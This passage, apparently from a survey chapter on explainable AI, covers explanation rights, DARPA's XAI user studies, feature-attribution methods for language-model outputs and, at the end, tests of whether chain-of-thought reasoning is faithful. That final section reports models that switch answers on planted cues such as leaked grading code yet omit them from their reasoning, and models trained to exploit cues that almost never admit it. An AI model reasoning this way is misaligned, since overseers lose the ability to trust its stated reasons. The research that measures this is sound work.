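Górski thinks companies can satisfy all these rights and still leave people no better off, a result he calls "regulatory fiction". His main evidence is that explanation methods were built for developers. When he and his colleagues showed lawyers passages of text in which such methods had highlighted some fragments, the lawyers were unsure what to make of them, because they were used to facts and chains of argument. He also cites rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors. Those rulings predate CK, which requires an explanation of the individual result, so that part of his complaint may be out of date.

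Górski proposes that companies give a justification that joins the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions in an argument the person can answer. He compares this to what is expected of judges, who must give reasons that stand up in law but need not describe their neurons or their mood. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than report that the expert has decided the matter, and Górski wants the same of a bank that relies on a credit agency.

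The comparison works for readability, but a justification can be plausible without being faithful. A lender whose model penalised an applicant's postcode could write a sound argument about their debts, and the applicant would then contest the wrong thing. A higher court can overturn a judge's decision if the reasons are bad, whereas the lender's model will go on penalising the postcode however well the applicant answers the argument about debt. The CK requirement to explain what the company actually applied guards against this, so a justification could only supplement a faithful explanation, not replace it. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, but somebody would then have to check the reasons given by this second system.

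According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explanation methods fails to do so. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues concluded that different areas of European law call for different properties in an explanation, and that existing methods do not fully provide them. A lack of faithfulness was among the main shortcomings.

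*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) assesses the methods more favorably. It scores them from 1 to 5 on several properties and weights each score by how strongly each provision of the AI Act seems to require that property. For Article 86, SHAP is among the best on faithfulness and robustness, while decision trees and Anchors, a method that finds rules sufficient for a prediction, do best on complexity. The ranking holds when the weights change, but it depends on the scores. A general score for SHAP's faithfulness is little evidence that any particular SHAP explanation is faithful, because the explanation can change with the baseline and the treatment of correlated features.

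Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the popular methods offer weak support to people who believe a decision was wrong. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant. If similar people deserve similar treatment, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal. Any model with a pass mark produces such pairs. In the loan model, for example, an income of 90 passes and 89.9 fails. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. That would suggest a fault in the model near this applicant, but the refusal could still be correct.

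They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- Incorrect data: the lender has wrong information, and correcting it would change the outcome.
- Conflicting models: other models with equally good support would have decided differently, so the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice among them.
- Overruling evidence: the lender ignored a fact that would have settled the matter, such as a guarantee from a wealthy relative.

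Applicants can gather the first kind of evidence themselves, and counterfactuals help with this more than the argument suggests. Suppose the two late payments belong to someone else with the same name, and the applicant's income is really 50. Correcting either entry alone would still leave the score below 600. The second row of the loan table shows the pair of entries that would reverse the refusal if both were wrong, so the applicant knows which entries to check, although the table cannot prove that they are wrong. The second kind is much harder to get, because only the lender can say which other models it considered. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that existing EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

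*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes a more modest proposal, that each explanation come with a card stating plainly which conclusions a reader can and cannot draw from it, based on mathematical guarantees about that explanation. Loan counterfactuals are one of its two worked examples. For the invented applicant, the card might state that an income of 90,000 would have been enough with everything else unchanged, that a smaller rise might also be enough if it lowers the debt ratio, and that the lender does not promise to use the same model next year. These statements would correct the most likely misreadings, but the lender could still choose a counterfactual that the applicant can do nothing about.

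## The DARPA programme and what people do with explanations

Experiments can test whether people draw the right conclusions from an explanation, and the defence agency DARPA paid for many of the early ones. Its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes two kinds of intended user. An intelligence analyst gets recommendations from software that searches huge collections of video and other data, and must decide which to pursue, knowing that many are false alarms. An operator of an autonomous vehicle needs to know how it will behave before sending it on a mission. Both depend on a system someone else built, so DARPA wanted explanations for end users more than for developers.

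### Eleven teams and 12,700 participants

DARPA funded eleven teams to build systems that explain themselves, and a twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. DARPA had three strategies in mind: modifying neural networks to learn features that are easier to explain, building models that are readable from the start, and experimenting on finished models from outside, as LIME does. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says the programme will give developers a range of options for trading performance against explainability. Gunning and Aha call their own chart of that trade-off "notional", which supports Rudin's complaint about it.

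Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation works only if it helps its user, so measuring its effectiveness requires experiments with people. Under the evaluation plan, users did a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with the same system but no explanations, or with a conventional system that could not explain itself. Comparing the same system with and without explanations separates their effect from the quality of the system's decisions. The teams could measure several things:

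- Satisfaction: how clear and useful the user finds the explanation.
- Mental model: whether the user can predict what the system will do and where it is weak.
- Task performance: whether the user makes better decisions.
- Trust: whether the user relies on the system when it deserves it.
- Correctability, for extra credit: whether the user can find and fix its errors.

A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw example X-rays that software had selected to teach them how a classifier recognises a collapsed lung. According to Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, they could then predict the classifier's answer better than they could predict the condition. They had a good mental model of the classifier, but this does not show that they diagnosed patients any better.

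Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, counts about 12,700 participants in its user studies, of whom some 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. That would be the most valuable finding for an analyst sorting out false alarms, but the slide gives no effect sizes, and the report it cites dates from May 2019, about halfway through the programme.

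DARPA had planned to test every team on one of two common problems in the second phase, but instead let them work on a wider range. This covered more fields but made it hard to tell whether one team's method was better than another's. The psychology team could not build a computational model of explanation and settled for a descriptive one. When the programme ended, its managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user and that measuring effectiveness still needed much more work.

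They had also become less sure of the trade-off, because some explanation techniques had improved accuracy. A technique from the University of California, Berkeley compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence from its training. It raised accuracy on photographs of birds from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent, with smaller gains for dogs and aircraft.

### Commercial toolkits and the engineers who use them

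Meanwhile, software companies made attribution methods available to any developer. In 2019, IBM released AI Explainability 360, a free collection of methods, and Microsoft released InterpretML, which offers additive models like the one for pneumonia alongside LIME and SHAP. Google added Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values to its cloud service late that year, and Amazon followed in 2020 with SageMaker Clarify, which uses a version of KernelSHAP. A developer could get an attribution from a few lines of code without thinking about the baseline, because the software supplied a default.

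For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations to find out who used explanation methods. The most common users were the organisations' own machine learning engineers, who wanted to debug models and check them before release. Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Nobody reported deploying a global method.

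One company in the study explained credit models for financial institutions. Before a launch, risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values to check that the model used the same features a person would. The company converted the values to percentages. For the refused applicant in the loan model, these would be 50 per cent for late payments, 29 per cent for income and 21 per cent for debt. Clearing the late payments would gain the applicant 160 of the 240 points they need for approval, or two-thirds, but the percentages might lead them to expect only half. The institutions' customer support staff could use these explanations, but applicants did not see them.

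The same company found that LIME's explanations often did not match human intuition. Instability may well have been the cause, as Bhatt and colleagues suggest. But choosing a method because its results look right favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are accurate. An unexpected explanation can also mean that the model has learned something strange, in which case engineers especially need to see it.

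Another company, which analysed video of drivers, found heat maps useful for revealing unexpected behaviour in its models. For example, its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could check one video this way but not 100 million frames, because averaging heat maps from different frames produces nothing meaningful.

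Organisations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. Experts often disagreed with the explanations, some took too long to compute, and some might reveal private training data. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the method kept picking the same few unusual customers for everyone.

Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most. Even there, explainability sometimes became a formality for executives. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites a similar finding from 22 interviews at the BBC, where formal policies call for explainability but teams interpret it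 differently.

### Data scientists and planted faults

If engineers are the main users, it matters whether they read the charts correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used altered census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Six participants had charts of an additive model from InterpretML, five had SHAP charts of boosted trees, and all received a tutorial. The problems they could find included four faults that the team had planted in the data.

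| Planted fault | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Three different labels for federal employees | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 |

Participants did better on two broader questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model. But on average, they rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike in predicted income at age 38, could not explain it, and decided that it made sense. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

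Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, only 18 per cent gave it a low rating for readiness.

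People who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately than those who saw SHAP's. This fits Rudin's preference for readable models, but the charts described two different models, and Rich Caruana, a co-author of the paper, had helped develop the additive model.

### Apartment prices and visible coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a simple model works helps ordinary people to use it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Some participants saw a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the coefficients. A further group had no model.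 The groups with a model saw the same apartments and nearly all the same predictions, so differences in their behaviour came from how the team presented the model.

People who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though they would generally have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's prediction.

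The last apartment in the test was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment much too high. Participants who could see the model's coefficients could have worked this out, but they corrected the price less than those who could not see them. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States.

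Seeing the model's coefficients seems to have made people worse at correcting its mistakes because it gave them too much information. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see the coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that some apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared.

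These results are evidence against showing a model's workings to someone who makes one quick decision after another. They are less relevant to the use Rudin and Caruana have in mind, where experts study the whole model before anyone relies on it. For a lender, the cheapest improvement may be to warn the loan officer when an application is unusual.

### Better decisions or more agreement

In many experiments on explanations, the model is more accurate than the participants, so people score higher when they agree with it more often. An explanation can therefore improve results just by being persuasive. The husky experiment used only a bad classifier, so an explanation could seem to help just by making people trust the classifier less.

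Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided both problems in 2021 by using models about as accurate as the participants. More than 1,500 online workers judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the law school admission test. Advice from the model improved their accuracy, but explanations brought no further improvement over showing how confident the model was. Explanations did make people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

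This seems to conflict with Turek's report that explanations help more when the system is wrong. DARPA's teams tried many kinds of explanation on many tasks, and some may have exposed errors better than Bansal's did. I still give more weight to Bansal's result, because the experiment was designed to distinguish better judgment from greater agreement with the system. A company that measured only satisfaction or trust would have counted the extra agreement as a success.

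### When methods disagree

People also have to choose between explanations that conflict. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for a 2022 paper, and 21 of them had met such conflicts in their work. The team then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tables, text and images, and found that they often disagreed. One of its measures is the overlap between the $k$ most important features according to methods $A$ and $B$:

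$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}.$$

For the refused applicant in the loan model, late payments and income have the two largest Shapley values. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood ranks late payments and debt highest, so the agreement for $k = 2$ is one half. With the widest neighbourhood, LIME also ranks late payments and income highest, and the agreement rises to 1, although the wide fit describes the model's behaviour for this applicant less well.

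Krishna's team also compared signs, which can differ even when both numbers are correct. LIME gives income a positive number because more income raises the score, while income's Shapley value is −80 because this applicant earns less than the reference applicant.

When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, many used rules of thumb, such as choosing the method with the better-known theory or the result that matched their intuition.

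### The 2026 surveys

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that researchers keep inventing methods without first settling what an explanation is for. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed new methods, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, and only 11 per cent included user studies.

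The 77 per cent is probably about right, but the smaller figures are less reliable. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them, and an error rate of around 12 per cent could change a figure of 11 per cent a lot. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods.

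| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 8.8% |
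| Found explanations at least moderately helpful | 76.5% |

In a sample this small, 8.8 per cent is three people. A survey of lenders would surely have found more interest in regulation. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer. They add that enthusiasm is weak evidence, because the data scientists in Kaur's study were enthusiastic about charts they misread. These critical studies agree partly because they share authors. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan worked on the apartment experiments, Kaur's study and the position paper, which Rudin also co-wrote.

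Among the respondents, 38.2 per cent had trouble fitting explanations into their work, perhaps partly because an attribution is a single, fixed answer. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) reports interviews with 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy who used methods such as LIME and SHAP, 24 of whom wanted some form of interactive dialogue. DARPA had promised "explanation dialogues" on its web page from the start.

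Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want researchers to stop developing methods, and they consider three objections to the change in priorities they propose. Existing methods may be too flawed to build a theory on. Quick, informal methods may help practitioners sooner. And in deep learning, working methods came before the theory, which is still incomplete, so explanation research might develop the same way.

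They answer the comparison with deep learning by saying that better predictions gave its researchers a clear sign of progress, which explanation research lacks. That is mostly true, but Kaur's study suggests a way to get one. Researchers could plant known faults in a model's data, give groups of people different explanations of the model, and count the faults each group finds.

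## Tracing a language model's output to its prompt

A language model writes text by making one prediction after another. It gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. For a prompt $x$, the probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product

$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

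A language model predicts each token as a classifier whose classes are the vocabulary, so LIME, Integrated Gradients and other methods for classifiers can explain each prediction. But a 300-token answer involves 300 predictions, and from the second onwards the model's inputs include tokens it has already generated.

Anyone who wants an explanation therefore has to choose whether to explain one token, a sentence or the whole answer. They could also ask why the answer was correct or incorrect, which is different from asking why its exact wording was probable. The features can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. A lawyer with a summary of 40 contracts may only need to know which contract a clause came from, while a developer puzzled by a wrong date may want the exact token. Explaining generated text also requires deciding whether the words already generated count as features, a choice that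 does not arise for a credit score.

### Two explanations of one French word

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates the choice of which text can receive credit with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the text before "noir" can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

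Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The second calculation compares the real prompt with a blank one and keeps the French words unchanged in both cases. This changes the baseline from blank text to a blank prompt followed by "Le chien est".

Nguyen wants anyone who reports an attribution for generated text to state an "attribution contract" with five parts: the score being explained, what the method holds fixed, the output, the process that generates it, and the features that can receive credit. Omitting these can lead to what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and an attribution gives most of the credit to the words just before it and little to the source document. This shows only what made the next word predictable. The model may still have misread a sentence in the document, so a developer would be wrong to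 conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error. To find such a sentence, the developer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and divide the credit for the invented fact among the parts of the document alone.

Nguyen measured how much these choices matter by applying Integrated Gradients to OLMoE, a small open model, as it answered 120 questions in at most 16 tokens each. On average, the answer's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the credit, the question 25 per cent and the standing instructions 10 per cent. The other 36 per cent went to formatting markers, much of it to the opening marker, which carries no content. When Nguyen excluded the earlier answer tokens from receiving credit, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and on average fewer than three of the top five tokens stayed the same.

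The choice of score mattered about as much. Explaining a token's probability and explaining the logarithm of that probability gave rankings with a correlation of only 0.47, even though the two scores always rise and fall together. The rankings differed because Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a path from a blank input, and the logarithm gives more weight to the parts of the path where the probability is still small.

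The attributions also did not add up to the change in output they should account for. The median gap was 121 per cent of that change with 50 steps and 47 per cent with 200. For image classifiers, a similar number of steps usually brings the gap within 5 per cent. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and the selection can switch suddenly as the input fades in from blank. These switches change the output, but the gradients miss that change. Keeping the selection of experts fixed reduced the median gap to 37 per cent with 50 steps and 17 per cent with 200.

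Even so, the rankings were informative. For 91 per cent of the generated tokens that Nguyen tested, removing tokens in order of attribution lowered the score faster than removing them at random, and the size of the gap had little relation to how well a ranking did. Nguyen correctly notes that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply here, because it covers only methods whose attributions add up to the total. But missing the total by half is no reason to trust the attributions more. The percentages may also differ for long answers, where the attribution is spread over many more generated words.

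### ContextCite

Many people use language models to answer questions about documents that they or a search tool supply. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, trace a statement in the answer back to parts of those documents, which they call sources. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word, but they mostly use sentences. The method works as follows:

1. Split the supplied text into sources.
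2. Pick a random subset of the sources and delete the rest. Every subset is equally likely, so on average half the text disappears.
3. Compute the probability that the model would give the original answer after reading the shortened text. The model does not write a new answer. Convert the probability into log odds, as in the pneumonia model, because they suit a weighted sum better.
4. Repeat this with other subsets, then use Lasso to fit a weighted sum that predicts the log odds from which sources were present. The weights are the attributions.

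This is LIME's procedure with passages as features, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite LIME as a precedent. Unlike LIME, ContextCite does not weight the altered texts by their closeness to the original, so it does not require a kernel width. But its scores therefore reflect the model's average behaviour over all the shortened texts, including many that are very unlike the full one.

The averaging helps when sources repeat each other. Suppose two sentences both give the temperature that the answer quotes, and the log odds of the answer are 4 if at least one sentence is present and −4 if neither is. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the log odds, so scoring sentences that way would give both zero. ContextCite's weighted sum, ignoring Lasso's penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 4, the average of the 8 it adds when the other is missing and the 0 it adds when the other is present.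 With only two sources, these weights are also the Shapley values.

ContextCite needs relatively few runs of the model because few sources usually matter. In one example, it needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would take 98. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that Lasso can fit an effective sum from fewer runs than there are sources when the model relies on only a small subset of them. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to delete one source at a time by using a smaller model as a stand-in.

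To test the weights, researchers delete new random subsets of the sources, add up the weights of those that remain, and check whether the totals fall in the same order as the answer's actual probabilities. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran this test on Meta's Llama 3 8B. ContextCite's rank correlation was 0.97 for questions about a single Wikipedia article, 0.94 for news summaries and 0.87 for questions that require combining several documents. They point out that the test favours ContextCite because it repeats the procedure that produced the weights, but the results are still good evidence that the effects of separate sources mostly add up. The lower correlation for combined documents makes sense because a fact that is useful only with another fact is an interaction, like debt and late payments in the loan model.

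Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the weights to select the most relevant sources. Asking the model again with only those sources improved its answers on several sets of questions. ContextCite could also consistently identify passages that an attacker had planted to control the answer.

### Following influence through earlier words

When a user selects one statement, ContextCite leaves the earlier part of the answer in place. Suppose an answer first copies two figures from a report and then adds them up. If ContextCite deletes the report, the total remains likely because both figures are still in the answer's first sentence, so the report gets almost no credit for the total.

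Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, designed a method called CAGE for such cases. Suppose a prompt contains the words A and B, and the model writes two words. The first owes 0.9 of its credit to A and 0.1 to B. The second owes 0.6 to the first output word and 0.4 to B. Looking only at direct links to the prompt, the second word seems to depend on B alone. CAGE passes the 0.6 back to wherever the first word's credit came from:

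- A receives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
- B receives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

In the translation example, the credit that "Le chien est" received for "noir" would pass back to whatever led to those words, presumably "The dog is". This differs from both of Nguyen's answers.

For longer texts, CAGE first applies an existing attribution method to every generated token or sentence, with everything before it as features. It sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that each output's credit sums to 1. The results form a matrix $A$, in which row $i$ shows what output $i$ owes directly to each earlier item. Adding up the routes of every length gives the total influence:

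$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The term $A^2$ covers routes through one intermediate output, and $A^3$ covers routes through two. The sum has finitely many nonzero terms because each piece of text can only influence text that comes after it. The items in the graph are pieces of text rather than parts of the network, so the graph does not show how the model computes anything internally.

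Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used three sets of tasks:

- Facts: the prompt gives nine claims from Wikipedia and asks for three of them.
- Math: the model solves word problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence."
- MorehopQA: the model answers questions with several steps, such as how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name.

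On the maths problems, they measured how many of the original sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. The largest gain, 134 per cent, was from 0.196 to 0.458. Much of the average gain comes from underlying methods that scored low without CAGE. The best score without CAGE, 0.582 for Integrated Gradients on one of the Qwen models, fell to 0.580 with it. The measure also assumes that the model should rely equally on every original sentence, so attributions are scored partly on how well they match the expected solution.

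The second test, which did not assume a correct solution, replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers in order of attribution and recorded how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by 11 to 16 per cent on average, although some differences were as small as 0.185 against 0.184. Walker and Ewetz report no running times. The underlying method must score each output against the earlier outputs as well as the prompt, but once the matrix exists, explaining any other part of the answer takes little computation.

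CAGE depends on two simplifications, dropping negative values and scaling the rest. Without negative values, it cannot show that a sentence in the prompt made an output less likely. But when Walker and Ewetz kept negative values and skipped the scaling, signs flipped along the chain and some values became extremely large. The scaling also makes the credit given to the prompt always sum to 1 for each output. Even if a model supplies a fact from its training, CAGE divides all the credit for it among the words of the prompt, whereas ContextCite can give every source a weight near zero.

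In a conversation with several turns, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies. *Tokengeist* (2026) extends this kind of tracing to such conversations, where an output may trace back to a user's document through those replies.

### Averaging over every possible word

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, measure the importance of a prompt token without deleting anything. Their score for the token in position $\mu$ is

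$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}.$$

The lower probability is a weighted average of the results of trying every token in the vocabulary in that position. Each result is weighted by the model's probability for that token there. A language model only predicts forwards, so the weights are calculated with Bayes' rule to account for the words that follow.

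Suppose "black" has a probability of 0.2 as the last word of "The dog is black". The model writes "noir" with a probability of 0.9 when that word is "black", and 0.01 on average when it is another word. If the word is unknown, the probability of "noir" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188, so the score is $\ln(0.9/0.188)$, or about 1.57. A negative score means the answer would have been more likely with other tokens in that position.

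The method draws replacements that fit the rest of the prompt, so it preserves correlations, which is one of the two treatments of missing features in the dispute over Shapley values. A token that the reader could guess from the surrounding text therefore scores near zero. If the prompt mentioned twice that the dog was black, the reader could guess each mention from the other, and both could score near zero even though the answer depends on the colour.

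Like ContextCite, the method attributes the output only to the prompt. It does not show how the prompt's influence passes through intermediate words, which CAGE reconstructs. It also requires far more computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of 30 tokens requires 1.5 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable replacements but have not yet tested how much computation that would save.

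They ran the method on seven prompts and eight small models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters. On six of the models, it roughly matched or beat LIME and four other methods in most comparisons. Seven prompts are too few to rank methods, but one case shows how the scores can help a developer. A small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe. Part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score, and the model's top-ranked replacement would have made the word something like "Sentence". When the team wrote "Sentence" instead, the model answered coherently.

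### Text with pieces missing

Most of these methods run the model on inputs unlike ordinary text. Deleting sentences at random can leave a "he" that refers to no one. Integrated Gradients scales the numbers that represent each word towards zero, passing through values that correspond to no word. The answer's probability may then fall because the input is unnatural rather than because information is missing, just as erasing random pixels lowers an image classifier's accuracy.

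Deleting whole sentences seems to disturb the model little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose deletion changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two, and found only a few even in long texts. If the gaps themselves disturbed the model much, most deletions would have had an effect. This evidence is weaker for ContextCite's own altered texts, which lack about half their sentences, and it does not apply to single words, whose deletion often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Deleting larger units therefore keeps the text more natural but shows less precisely which part of it influenced the output.

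Replacing a word with a plausible alternative keeps the text natural but adds new information. If "white" replaces "black", the probability of "noir" falls partly because the new prompt makes "blanc" more likely. Shilpika and colleagues average over many replacements, which takes more computing time but makes the result depend less on any one of them.

### Influence and support

A source can have a high score without supporting the statement. Suppose an article says that 20 of 200 patients improved, and the answer says that 200 did. Deleting the article's sentence would make the answer much less likely, so the sentence gets a high score even though it contradicts the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies those that support it. ContextCite performs contributive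 attribution. They combine the two by checking whether the highest-scoring sources support the statement, on the theory that an unsupported statement is less likely to be accurate. A language model was much better at verifying its own statements when given these sources.

A passage can also support the output and still score low. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a manual for pandas, a programming library, which correctly says that a command works in version 1. If the model had already learned this in training, deleting the passage changes nothing, so it scores near zero. Software that kept only high-scoring passages would discard evidence that a reader needs.

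To test this, they trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents and gave them 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the extra training. They compared how ContextCite and three other methods ranked the passages before and after the extra training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33, so the lowest agreement was close to chance. They also could not tell from the methods' scores which passages the model had already learned from. When they used a rule to turn the scores into guesses, the best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

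Trinh and colleagues consider the changed rankings a failure, because a passage supports an answer whether or not the model already knows the content. The changed rankings may be correct by ContextCite's definition, since a passage no longer influences a model that can answer without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues present low scores for every source as a useful sign that a statement came from the model's training. Trinh and colleagues' experiment also lacks a comparison with extra training on unrelated documents, which might have changed the rankings too.

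Their other measure avoids this dispute by scoring whether the model answers correctly instead of how likely its original wording is. Given only the passage that ContextCite ranked first, the largest model achieved 57 per cent of the accuracy gain it got from all six passages. Removing that passage from the six reduced the gain by only 7 per cent, because the others contained much of the same information. A test that only removes text would therefore make the passage look almost irrelevant, even though it was often enough on its own for the model to answer correctly.

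## Checking the reasons language models give for their answers

Deleting passages from a prompt shows what influenced an answer, but most users just read the reasons the model writes. A language model can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. This often makes the answer more accurate, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains. This text can be mistaken for an explanation of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

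The way a language model generates text does not guarantee that its written reasoning records what determined its answer. Suppose a bank's language model favours certain postcodes when it assesses loan applications. It may still write that a refused applicant has too much debt, because people often write that about refused loans, and this reason would sound plausible even if the postcode had determined the decision.

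### Planting a cue

Researchers cannot look up the true reasons for a model's answer, so they add something that could influence the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in a 2023 paper, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They built sets of similar cases that differed in one biasing feature, according to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that one such feature was an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

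Later versions mostly follow the same steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A).
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to that option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue. Another language model usually judges this.

This is the reverse of ablation because it adds an input instead of removing one. The first three steps identify something that changed the answer, and the fourth checks whether the text mentions it.

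Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, applied the test to reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, an answer key in the question's metadata and leaked grading code. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. When training rewarded models for exploiting a cue, they exploited it more but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

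### Results on newer models

Young ran the six cues on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, but the gap may exist only because final answers are much shorter than the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the cue.

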